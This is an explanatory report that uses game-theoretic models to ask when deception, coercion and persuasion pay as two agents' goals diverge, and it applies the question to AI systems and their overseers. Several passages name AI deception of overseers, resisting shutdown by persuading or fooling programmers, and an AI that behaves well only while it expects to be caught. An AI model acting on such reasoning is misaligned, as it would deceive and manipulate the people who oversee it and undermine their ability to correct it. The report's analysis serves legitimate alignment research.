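# Goal divergence and the usefulness of deception, coercion and persuasion

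## The range from common interest to pure conflict, and three skills

Deception, coercion and persuasion are three ways for one agent to get what it wants by changing what another agent does. An agent is anything that chooses between actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a company, a state or perhaps a computer program. How useful the three skills are depends partly on how much the two agents' goals differ. Economists and political scientists have studied this relationship since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

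In this example with invented figures, a financial adviser's client can buy one of two funds, North or South, or leave the money in a bank deposit. One fund will earn the client $10,000 this year and the other $4,000, while the deposit is guaranteed to earn $8,000. The adviser knows which fund will earn more, but the client thinks each is equally likely to be the better one.

If the adviser's fee is a tenth of whatever the client earns, both want the client in the better fund. Under a second contract, the adviser gets a tenth of what the funds earn, nothing on the deposit, and an $800 commission on every sale of South. The two still agree on the best choice in years when South is the better fund, but honest advice costs the adviser $200 in years when North is better. Under a third contract, the adviser pays the client's earnings out of his own pocket, as a bookmaker would, so he loses every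 dollar the client makes.

In a year when North is the better fund, the three contracts look like this:

| Client's choice | Client earns | Adviser, same interests | Adviser, partly different interests | Adviser, opposed interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | −$10,000 |
| Deposit | $8,000 | $800 | $0 | −$8,000 |
| South | $4,000 | $400 | $1,200 | −$4,000 |

The dollar figures are payoffs, numbers that express how much an agent values an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, agents compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A strategy is an agent's full plan for what to do in each situation it may face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

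Each contract is an example of a class of games. In a common-interest game, both agents rank all outcomes the same way. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same total, here zero, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. All other games are mixed-motive games, in which the agents agree about some outcomes and disagree about others. Under the commission contract, for example, adviser and client both prefer North to the deposit but disagree about South. Goal divergence, meaning how far two agents' preferences over outcomes differ, can be small or large in mixed-motive games, and researchers have proposed several ways to quantify it.

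### Schelling's classification

The classification comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) uses an example to show that the payoffs alone determine a game's class. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win by meeting at any station, it is pure common interest. If both win by meeting but each prefers a different meeting place, their interests partly align and partly conflict. Schelling thought this combination was the essence of bargaining.

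Two agents can rank outcomes in exactly opposite order and still not be in pure conflict. Suppose three outcomes give them payoffs of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10). Both would take the middle outcome for certain over a coin toss between the other two, which is worth only 5 to each, so they have something to agree on. Schelling therefore required the payoffs in a strictly pure game to lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, as they do in constant-sum games. He also insisted on counting every outcome the agents can bring about, including threatened ones. A game of common interest becomes mixed if one partner in a joint project can threaten to wreck it unless the other pays, and a game of pure conflict becomes mixed if an opponent can threaten extra damage. This is one reason why threats belong mainly to the middle of the range.

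Schelling put most real conflicts in that middle. He called pure conflict "a special case" that would arise in a war of extermination but not in other wars, since both sides usually gain by limiting the destruction. In a later preface, Schelling recalled that even John Strachey, a former British defence minister, had always supposed that conflict and common interest could exist side by side but were separable, until he read the book. The background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, credits Schelling with turning attention from games like chess to the mixture of conflict and common interest, which it finds in almost all decisions that involve several people.

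A count of simple games also suggests that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. A third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by joining against the other. But the count gives every game equal weight, and some games occur more often than others in real life, so it cannot establish that pure conflict is rare in the real world. The paper presents that claim as its authors' belief, which is reasonable.

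### Deception, coercion, persuasion

Suppose now that North is the better fund and the adviser wants to sell South.

- He can say that North is about to close. This is deception: acting so that another agent forms a false belief from which the deceiver gains.
- He can refuse to hand over the client's tax papers until the client buys South. This is coercion: changing another agent's choice by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses.
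- He can show the client a chart of the ten years in which South did best, every figure correct, and leave the other charts in the drawer. This is persuasion: changing another agent's choice by selecting what information it receives, whether or not anything false is said.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lines for AI agents, based on how each kind of influence affects the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception corrupts the facts from which the target reasons, and coercion changes the penalties attached to its options. Lies therefore don't count as persuasion. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists use "persuasion" for games in which an agent can withhold information but cannot lie.

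The skills mix in practice. An adviser who threatens to keep the tax papers but never would is coercing by deception. Bargaining is a harder case, which Schelling used to separate two kinds of fooling. A buyer who lies about his income deceives the seller about a fact. Another buyer would pay twenty, and the seller knows it, but the buyer announces that he will not go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, he may not have been fooled, because the buyer may have meant it. If the buyer has also made a binding bet that he forfeits by paying more, the announcement is true. He has then won by commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance in a way others can see.

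### Lying and deceiving

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) defines lying and deception separately and shows that each can occur without the other. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, so one can identify it without knowing anything about the audience. Deception depends on the audience, because a message deceives if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth.

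When every seller calls his product the best in the world and every buyer discounts the claim, the sellers are lying but not deceiving anyone. Sobel uses the usual term for this, puffery. Using true statements to deceive is called paltering. The adviser's chart is an example if the client assumes it shows the whole record.

Philosophers tend to define lying more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition requires the speaker to intend that someone believe the statement. Ordinary usage seems to fall between the broader and narrower definitions. Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features made people more likely to call the statement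 a lie, but the speaker's belief had the largest effect.

The boundary between deception and persuasion is the awkward one for studying usefulness. Sobel compares a message with the best thing the speaker could have said. By that standard, someone who tells half of what he knows can deceive even if he leaves the listener better informed than before, because he could have told the rest. Compared with what the listener believed beforehand, the same half-truth is a help. Sobel's definition also doesn't depend on who benefits, so it includes a doctor who hides a prognosis purely out of kindness. This report excludes that case because it uses a narrower sense of deception, in which the deceiver has to gain.

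### What a skill is worth

The value of a skill is an agent's expected payoff with the skill minus its expected payoff without it. Decision theorists value information in the same way. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) notes that information valued like this never has negative value, but only under certain idealised assumptions. One of these, that other agents cannot read the mind of the agent holding the information, matters a good deal for skills.

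The ability to lie is worth the difference in average earnings between an adviser who can lie and one who must always name the better fund. The client here is a credulous listener, who takes messages at face value. Under the shared-interest contract the ability is worth nothing, since a lie would cut the adviser's fee from $1,000 to $400. Under the commission contract the honest adviser earns $1,000 when North is better and $1,800 when South is, an average of $1,400. The adviser who can lie names South every year and averages $1,500, so the ability is worth $100. Under the bookmaker's contract it is worth $6,000.

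These are gains from a lie that nobody sees coming. Now let the client be a strategic listener, one who knows the commission contract and discounts the advice accordingly. If the adviser named South every year, the advice would carry no information, either fund would be worth $7,000 to the client on average, and the client would choose the deposit and leave the adviser with nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which some information gets through:

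1. When South is better, the adviser says so. When North is better, he names South half the time and tells the truth the other half.
2. A client who hears "South" can therefore be two-thirds sure that it is true. Buying South is then worth ⅔ × $10,000 + ⅓ × $4,000 = $8,000, the same as the deposit, so the client has no reason to prefer either, and buys South five times in six.
3. When North is better, the truth brings the adviser $1,000 and the lie brings ⅚ × $1,200, again $1,000. He has no reason to change his habits either.

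The adviser now averages $1,250, $150 less than the adviser who cannot lie. The client also does worse, with $8,500 instead of $10,000. The ability to lie therefore gains the adviser $100 when used once on a trusting client, but loses the adviser $150 when everyone knows about it. The lies in this equilibrium still deceive by Sobel's test, because the truth would have made the client certain of North, while the lie leaves the client believing in it with a probability of only one-third. The client knows that the adviser sometimes lies but cannot tell when.

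Sobel points out that the same loss occurs in a broad class of cheap-talk games, where messages are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. In these games, the ability to lie hurts both sides on average, including the speaker. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, find something similar when lying carries a penalty. Within limits, the speaker can prefer a larger penalty, because listeners see through predictable exaggeration and a speaker who keeps exaggerating incurs the penalty without fooling anyone.

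Reputation works differently for coercion, because a coercer usually needs others to know what he can do. A threat that the other side has never heard of changes nothing. Even so, Schelling warned that intelligence, wealth, strength and skill in debate "often have a contrary value" in bargaining. A man who says he will stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A visibly shrewd negotiator has trouble seeming that stubborn.

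### The claim about differing goals

The claim to be tested is that deception, coercion and persuasion are useful in nearly all interactions between agents whose goals differ. It derives from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent reach its final goals across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such aims have instrumental value, which is value as a means to an end. Bostrom discusses five kinds: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, improving technology and acquiring resources.

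None of the three skills is on Bostrom's list. They do appear in *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The entry lists as "plausibly/probably convergent" the strategies of persuading programmers not to shut an AI down, making them falsely believe that they have done so, and manipulating people who have power over it. These strategies follow closely from Bostrom's aims, because an agent that needs to keep running has a reason to influence people who can switch it off. But the entry starts from an AI that wants to convert as much matter as possible into one tiny pattern, a goal about as far from its makers' wishes as possible, so its conclusions may not hold for agents who differ over an $800 commission. Bostrom also cautioned that the presence of other powerful agents complicates his examples in ways not yet fully understood.

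The claim is also trivial if "useful" means only that a skill never lowers an agent's expected payoff. Any skill that is secret, takes no resources and is easy to leave unused meets that standard for an agent who chooses well, even an adviser who shares his client's interests and never lies. The claim has content only if it means that the skill raises the expected payoff, after allowing for what listeners know and the consequences of failure.

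When one agent is an AI system and the other is its overseer or user, goal divergence is called misalignment. The question is then how misaligned an AI must be before deceiving, threatening or persuading those people serves its goals better than not doing so. The slightest misalignment might be enough, or there might be a threshold, which could differ between skills and depend on how credulous the people are, how serious the consequences of getting caught would be, and how much is at stake.

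## Measuring how far two agents' goals diverge

Finding the level of divergence at which deception becomes useful requires a scale. Its ends are easy to define, with common-interest games at one and constant-sum games at the other. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen measures for the games in between, which need different inputs and sometimes rank the same games differently.

### Payoff correlation

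The obvious measure is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs across all possible outcomes. It runs from 1, when the payoffs rise and fall together in strict proportion, to −1, when one falls in strict proportion as the other rises. A value of −1 amounts to Schelling's straight-line condition for pure conflict. Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs, or doubling them, does not change the correlation, which is useful because a payoff scale has no natural zero or unit.

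For the adviser who earns a commission on South, the correlation over both kinds of year is 0.22, compared with 1 and −1 under the other two contracts. It is 0.60 in years when South is the better fund and −0.34 in years when North is. Without the bank deposit, the correlation in North years would drop to −1, because adviser and client would have only two options and would disagree about which was better. But the adviser has only $200 at stake in that disagreement. Correlation reflects the direction of a disagreement but not its size, and it depends on which options are included.

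The prisoner's dilemma, probably the best-known mixed-motive game, illustrates a different difficulty. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player's average payoff over the four cells is 2.25. The squared deviations from that average sum to 14.75 for each player, and the products of the two players' deviations sum to −10.25, so the correlation is −10.25 / 14.75, or about −0.69. The correlation is the same whether the players always cooperate or always defect.

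### Turner's question and Kosoy's answer

In 2021 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked how to measure where any two-player game falls between constant-sum games and common-payoff games, in which both players receive the same payoff from each outcome. He wanted a number with a fixed range, lowest for constant-sum games and highest for common-payoff games, that would not change if someone added 3 to one player's payoffs or halved them. He thought it should probably depend on the strategies the players use. It should also allow one value for A toward B and another for B toward A, because A may act in B's interests while B ignores A's.

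Turner saw some merit in correlation but had three objections. Correlation is symmetric, so it cannot reflect one-sided goodwill. It does not depend on what the players do. It also gives equal weight to every outcome, including those that neither player would choose.

A hypothetical example shows how much this last problem can matter. Ann and Ben each earn $1 if Ben picks a poor plan and $2 if he picks a good one. Ann could also give Ben $10 and get nothing in return. Across the four possible outcomes, the correlation between their earnings is −0.98, even though Ann will keep her $10 and both want Ben to pick the good plan.

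Leaving out Ann's gift, because giving it makes her worse off whatever Ben does, would make the correlation 1. But the same rule would also remove Ben's poor plan, leaving a single outcome and nothing to correlate. The rule also suits coercion poorly, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so the rule would tend to remove the options that threats depend on.

Turner considers his question solved by an answer from Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher. Her measure holds A's strategy fixed and looks at how well B's act serves A, compared with the worst and the best that B could have done:

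alignment of B with A = (A's payoff − A's worst payoff) / (A's best payoff − A's worst payoff)

In the prisoner's dilemma, if A cooperates, B can give A either 3 or 0. B's cooperation gives A 3, so B's alignment with A is (3 − 0) / (3 − 0) = 1. If A defects, B can give A either 5 or 1. B's defection gives A 1, so B's alignment with A is (1 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0. When both players cooperate, each one's alignment with the other is 1, and when both defect, it is 0. If B cooperates while A defects, B's alignment with A is 1 and A's alignment with B is 0. A player who cooperates seven times in ten scores 0.7.

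The formula leaves out B's own payoffs, so a chess player who throws a game counts as perfectly aligned with his opponent, even though chess is a constant-sum game. The formula gives the expected result of 0 only if we assume that B plays to win. Assuming that both players are in equilibrium can leave the measure undefined. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, A shows heads half the time, so nothing B does affects A's chances of winning, and the formula divides zero by zero. Kosoy suggests fixing this by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

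Some participants objected that the payoffs already fix how aligned the players are. Payoffs in game theory normally represent everything a player cares about, so someone who knowingly picks the lower number is playing a different game from the one in the table. Turner replied that a game is just a table of payoffs, and that a player can have preferences without always acting on them. His critics accepted that players make mistakes, but asked what it could mean for an agent to want one thing and reliably do the opposite. Another objection was that Kosoy had graded an act, whereas people who talk about alignment usually mean an agent's incentives or its conduct over a wide range of situations.

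The critics are right here, because anyone who asks how divergence changes conduct needs a measure that doesn't already include conduct. An AI that wanted to deceive its overseers, but behaved well because it expected them to catch it, would score 1 on Kosoy's measure as long as it behaved well. The measure is more useful for describing results. An adviser on commission who recommends South every year to a trusting client scores 1 in the years when South is better and 0 in the years when North is, although the contract and goals stay the same.

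### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies delegation games, in which several people, the principals, each hand their decisions to a machine, the agent, and the machines then interact. It separates goals from conduct by treating alignment as a property of the payoffs and capability as how well the agents play. The paper rejects counting only the outcomes that could occur in equilibrium, an approach two of Turner's objections might suggest, because the result of a game doesn't change how far the players' preferences disagree.

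To compute the alignment between one principal and one agent, they proceed as follows:

1. Shift each side's payoffs so that they centre on zero, and divide them by a measure of their overall size. Two sets of payoffs that express the same preferences then become identical.
2. Measure the distance between the principal's adjusted payoffs and the agent's.
3. Halve the distance and subtract it from 1.

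The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. Several definitions of the centre and the size are acceptable. With those that Sourbut and colleagues chose for their experiments, the measure is a rescaling of the payoff correlation r, equal to 1 − √((1 − r)/2). The adviser on commission, with a correlation of 0.22, has an alignment of 0.37. If an agent's payoffs are uncorrelated with its principal's, the alignment is 0.29, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that their goals are unrelated.

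They also define collective alignment, which covers a whole group. It compares each player's preferences with those of an imaginary player who cares only about the group's total welfare, and it gives more weight to players with stronger preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it is 0.08.

These measures give an upper bound on how much welfare can be lost. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff would be 5 if both players could have their favourite outcome at once, but the highest average in any possible outcome is 3. The paper proves that the gap between these two averages is at most a multiple of one minus the collective alignment. For this game the bound is about 3.5, and the actual gap is 2.

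The main theorem is about the principals' loss, meaning how far they end up below the best result available to them. The loss cannot exceed the sum of three terms:

- the misalignment between each agent and its own principal, multiplied by a factor that reflects how strong the principals' preferences are
- the welfare that the agents fail to secure even by their own standards, through incompetence or failure to cooperate
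- a remainder, which can arise when the agents' payoffs give some principals more weight than the principals' own payoffs do.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the welfare loss, so poor alignment allows a large loss but doesn't imply one. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that in some games every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays without error, yet the only equilibrium wastes almost all of the available welfare. The same can happen when collective alignment is arbitrarily close to 1. In simulations with randomly generated games, however, the principals' average welfare rose with each of the measures, which suggests that such cases are unusual, at least among random games. None of these results distinguishes an agent that lies to its principal from one that simply chooses a bad action, so the bounds cannot establish when deception benefits an agent.

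### Measures for advice

*Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) measures common interest in games where a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver chooses an act. For each state, it calculates the share of pairs of acts that the sender and receiver rank in opposite order. The measure, C, is one minus the average of that share across states, so it runs from 0 (opposite rankings in every state) to 1 (identical rankings).

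In years when North is better, the client ranks North first, the deposit second and South third, while the adviser on commission ranks South first, North second and the deposit third. They disagree about two of the three pairs. In years when South is better, they disagree only about the deposit and North, which is one of the three pairs, so C is 0.5.

C needs only rankings, which are much easier to learn than exact payoffs, but it ignores the size of a disagreement. C is 0.5 for this contract whether the commission is $601 or $60,000. It is 0 for Schelling's three outcomes of (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), even though (7, 7) is an attractive compromise. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore refine C by adding to both rankings an imaginary act worth the agent's average payoff in that state. Both of Schelling's players prefer 7 to their average of about 5.7, so the refined measure is above 0.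 Godfrey-Smith and Martínez also measure separately how much each agent's best act varies with the state, because if the same act is always best for both agents, C can be 1 even though they have nothing useful to tell each other.

Economists who study advice more often use the bias, b, the distance between the action the speaker wants and the action the listener would choose if fully informed. Suppose the right amount for a client to invest in shares is somewhere between nothing and $100,000, depending on facts that only the adviser knows. If the adviser always wants the client to invest $10,000 more than that amount, b is $10,000, or 0.1 of the range. In the standard version, each side's payoff falls with the square of the distance between the amount invested and the amount that side wants.

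The bias is easy to interpret and, unlike C, reflects how far apart the two sides are. But it applies only when the possible actions lie along a line and the speaker's preferred action differs from the listener's in a regular way. A bias of 0.1 means little unless you know the range of uncertainty, and it doesn't show how much money or harm a unit of distance represents. No value of b produces a constant-sum game. For example, an adviser who wants the client to invest far too much still agrees with the client that investing far too little is a mistake.

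### Partial concern for the other agent

If an AI cares partly about its user and partly about something else, one can write its goal as w × the user's payoff + (1 − w) × the AI's own concern, where w is a weight from 0 to 1. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) extends this by giving every player a weight on every player's payoff, including negative weights for players who want to harm each other. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

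A gradual change in w can produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma give weight w to the other's payoff and 1 − w to their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − w), so cooperating is at least as good once w reaches 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is at least as good once w reaches 0.2. Below 0.2, players who care a little about each other still defect, as they would if they didn't care at all.

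*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) expresses such thresholds as the largest share of its own reward that each player can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs, the share is three-quarters, which corresponds to a w of 0.25. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) applies the same idea to games played over many steps.

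One can sometimes convert w into the other measures. If the AI's own concern is uncorrelated with the user's payoff and varies just as much, a weight of 0.5 on the user's payoff gives a correlation of 0.71 between that payoff and the AI's whole goal. In the investment example, an adviser who would want $10,000 too much in shares based on their own concern alone wants $2,000 too much when they give the client's payoff a weight of 0.8, so b is (1 − w) × $10,000.

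The effect of w depends on how much each payoff varies, so w can't be read as a percentage of goodwill. Suppose an AI gives weight 0.99 to its user's payoff, which varies by at most 1 point between outcomes, and 0.01 to a concern of its own that varies by 1,000 points. The user's payoff can then shift the AI's total by at most 0.99 points, while the AI's own concern can shift it by 10. A higher w also doesn't always mean closer goals when both agents have such weights. Their goals are identical at w = 0.5, but at w = 1 they have swapped goals and are as far apart as at w = 0.

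### Conflict of interest in bargaining

None of the measures so far singles out what happens if the two sides fail to agree, which matters a great deal in bargaining. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built an index around that outcome in *Conflict of Interest* (1970). *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) explains the index as the share of the two sides' possible joint demands that no available outcome can satisfy.

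Suppose two companies must agree on a technical standard. One standard gives them payoffs of (4, 3), the other gives (3, 4), and failure to agree gives (1, 2). On a graph of the two payoffs, the demands they might make fill a rectangle from the no-agreement point (1, 2) to the point (4, 4), where each company would get its favourite result. The rectangle has an area of 3 × 2 = 6. The demands that neither standard can satisfy fill a square of area 1 in the corner at (4, 4), so the index, which is the square's share of the rectangle, is 1/6. If the companies can choose a standard by tossing a coin with any odds they like, they can satisfy half of the demands in the square on average, and the index falls to 1/12.

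Hausken objects mainly to how the index changes when failing to agree becomes worse. If the no-agreement payoffs drop to (1, 1), the rectangle's area grows to 9 and the index falls to 1/9. Axelrod reasoned that people have more reason to give in when holding out could hurt them more. But Hausken argues that the worse failure would be for your opponent, the more reason you have to insist. An alternative measure he proposes, based on each side's incentive to be stubborn, rises from 8/9 to its maximum of 1 in the same example.

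Hausken's measure equals 1 whenever the two sides have equal incentives to be stubborn, whether they are arguing over a penny or a trillion dollars, so it reflects how evenly matched they are more than how much they disagree. Axelrod's index is the better measure of divergence. Hausken's criticism still matters for threats, because stubbornness can be profitable even when Axelrod's index is low.

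### Which measure suits which question

Goal divergence has no single scale, even with only three outcomes and two agents who don't try to trick each other. Suppose the three outcomes give one pair of agents payoffs of (10, 1), (9, 0) and (0, 10), and give another pair (10, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 10). The first pair is further apart by correlation (−0.98 against −0.65), but the second pair is further apart by C (0 against 1/3).

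The prisoner's dilemma is just as hard to place. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) cites a proof that every game splits in exactly one way into a part where the players' interests align and a part where they oppose each other. In this split, the prisoner's dilemma has no opposed part, even though the players' payoffs have a correlation of −0.69. When either player switches strategy, that player's gain equals the change in a single function, which is worth 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects and 3 at mutual defection. "Aligned" here describes the players' incentives to change their strategies, and has little to do with whether one gains at the other's expense.

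The right measure therefore depends on the question. C and b suit lying and persuasion because both compare what the speaker and the listener want done once the facts are known. C is enough when only the rankings are available, but b is better for deciding whether a lie is worth a penalty, provided the stakes are also known. Axelrod's index is the natural choice for threats because it accounts for what happens without an agreement. Correlation suits agents whose goals arose separately, such as artificial agents with randomly drawn rewards. For an AI and its overseers, w describes the divergence most directly, as long as one states how much the AI's own concern can vary. When researchers assign a goal to a language model and watch what it does, the assigned goal creates the divergence, and Kosoy's measure can score how the model's act affected the user.

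## Deceiving a listener who knows the speaker's interests

The bias, b, comes from the Crawford–Sobel model of advice, published in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The model combines cheap talk with a strategic listener who also knows how likely each situation is, which makes the listener about the hardest kind to deceive.

In the standard version, the speaker learns the state, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The speaker then sends a message and the listener picks an action, with these losses:

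listener's loss = (action − state)²

speaker's loss = (action − state − b)²

In the earlier investment example, the state is the right amount for the client to put into shares. Let b be 0.04 of the $100,000 range, so the adviser always wants the client to invest $4,000 more than the right amount.

### Why exact honesty fails

Suppose the client believes any figure the adviser names. When the right amount is $30,000, the adviser says $34,000 and gets what he wants. A client who expects this subtracts $4,000, so the adviser has a reason to say $38,000, and they can go on correcting for each other without settling. The same would happen with a bias of one dollar. Whenever the client can work out the exact amount from what the adviser says, the adviser does better by saying what he would say if the amount were slightly larger.

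A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a political example. A presidential adviser who likes military intervention tells the president that this particular conflict is very serious, without mentioning his own preference.

### Vague statements that survive

Now suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the right amount is below or above some boundary t. A client who hears "low" invests t/2, the middle of the lower interval, and one who hears "high" invests (1 + t)/2. When the right amount is exactly t, the adviser wants t + b. If he is to switch from "low" to "high" at that point, the two investments must be equally far from what he wants:

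t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2]

This gives t = ½ − 2b, or $42,000 in the example. The client then invests $21,000 after "low" and $71,000 after "high". If the right amount is $30,000, the adviser would like the client to invest $34,000. "High" would overshoot that by $37,000, while "low" falls only $13,000 short, so he truthfully says "low". He would still like to exaggerate a little, but he can't do so with only two messages.

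The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more than two intervals:

1. Let the interval below the boundary have length L and the one above it length M. The client's two possible actions are then L/2 below the boundary and M/2 above it.
2. At the boundary, the speaker wants a point b above it. That point is equally far from both actions when M/2 − b = L/2 + b.
3. So M = L + 4b, which means that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

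The lengths have to add up to 1, which limits how many intervals fit. With N intervals, the first has length [1 − 2bN(N − 1)]/N, and this must be positive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. For b = 0.04 the expression comes to 3.07, so there can be four intervals:

| Right amount | Length of interval | Client invests |
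|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1,000 | 0.01 | $500 |
| $1,000 to $18,000 | 0.17 | $9,500 |
| $18,000 to $51,000 | 0.33 | $34,500 |
| $51,000 to $100,000 | 0.49 | $75,500 |

The adviser can be fairly precise when he recommends a small investment, because that goes against his bias. His recommendations of large investments are vague, because the client has more reason to doubt them.

Once b reaches 1/4, which here is a bias of $25,000, only one interval fits and the client learns nothing from the adviser. This happens even though they still agree that the investment should be larger when the right amount is larger.

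### What the freedom to mislead costs the speaker

Within an interval of length L, the client's average squared error is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over the four intervals gives the client an expected loss of about 0.0132. Because the client's errors average out to zero, the adviser's bias always makes his expected loss b² higher than the client's, or about 0.0148.

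An adviser who had to state the exact amount would lose only b², or 0.0016. His client would invest the right amount every time, and he would be $4,000 short of what he wanted. Being able to mislead therefore makes his loss about nine times as large. The same calculation for other biases, taking the largest number of intervals each time, gives:

| Bias b | Intervals | Speaker's loss if free to mislead | Speaker's loss if forced to be exact | Cost of the freedom |
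|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.1008 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |

The speaker's freedom to lie hurts both sides more as their goals move apart, until the bias b reaches 1/4 and communication stops entirely. At every positive bias, both would gain if the speaker could commit to telling the truth, but a promise to be honest is also cheap talk and doesn't bind him.

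These figures assume the equilibrium with the most intervals, which is the best case for communication. The model also has an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to one. With only one interval, the speaker's words carry no information and the listener ignores them, as a president would ignore an adviser who recommends cutting interest rates whatever the state of the economy. Sobel and Crawford showed that, before the speaker learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Their result about the form of these equilibria has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair its proof.

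*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives one reason to expect two agents to reach the best equilibrium. It assumes that messages have an agreed order, so that stronger words never mean a smaller amount. If each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest behaviour, the two end up with the most informative equilibrium, under a technical condition that the standard version of the game meets. In that equilibrium, a speaker who wants larger actions uses only the strongest words available, which is the puffery described earlier. On a ten-point scale of enthusiasm, the adviser with four things to say would use only the scores from 7 to 10.

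Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found that adding random errors to the messages can improve welfare. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models in the adviser's role reveal much more than they would in any of these equilibria.

### Withholding and deceiving

The adviser with four intervals never has to say anything false. A client who hears "between $18,000 and $51,000" forms a vague but true belief. The adviser still benefits from his choice of message. When the right amount is $19,000, this message leads the client to invest $34,500, although the message for the interval below would have led to $9,500, which is closer to the right amount.

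Researchers disagree about whether to call such vagueness deception. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) discusses a game in which the speaker uses one message for two different states. In both states, a compromise act gives the speaker 10 and the listener 8. If the speaker revealed the state, the listener would switch to an act that gives the speaker 2 and the listener 10. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counts this as deception, partly because the message makes a state other than the actual one seem more likely. Shea and colleagues call it strategic withholding, because the listener only acts on something true. For them, deception requires a false message that leads the listener to act in a way that benefits the speaker and harms the listener.

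Their view fits this report's definition of deception, which requires a false belief. Deception can still occur in equilibrium, for example when the adviser on commission names South in a year when North is better and the client buys South.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a constant-sum game, no message can help a strategic listener. This holds without any assumption about intervals or squares. When the adviser pays the client's earnings out of his own pocket, a client who ignores him can still buy the deposit and earn $8,000. If listening to him raised the client's average to $8,500, the adviser could cut his payment to $8,000 or less by choosing his words at random, because a client who follows random advice can't do better than one who chooses without advice. So he would not keep giving advice that helped. The client never has to accept less than $8,000, so in any equilibrium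 the client gets exactly $8,000, and the advice is worth nothing to either of them.

This adviser benefits from being free to mislead only because he would otherwise have to tell the truth. If he had to name the better fund, he would pay $10,000 every year. Here are the average earnings of four advisers whose clients know their contracts. The third contract is new and raises the commission on South from $800 to $60,000.

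| Contract | Must name the better fund | Free to mislead | Value of the freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same interests | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $800 commission on South | $1,400 | $1,250 | −$150 |
| $60,000 commission on South | $31,000 | $1,005 | −$29,995 |
| Opposed interests | −$10,000 | −$8,000 | $2,000 |

In equilibrium, the adviser lies as often for a $60,000 commission as for an $800 one. The client therefore learns as much from him in both cases, but with the larger commission follows a recommendation to buy South only about one time in sixty, because the adviser would always lie if the client bought more often.

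The value of misleading a strategic listener thus starts at zero and becomes more negative as the commission grows, but it is positive when interests are completely opposed. Even then, the adviser could earn the same $2,000 by saying nothing as by lying.

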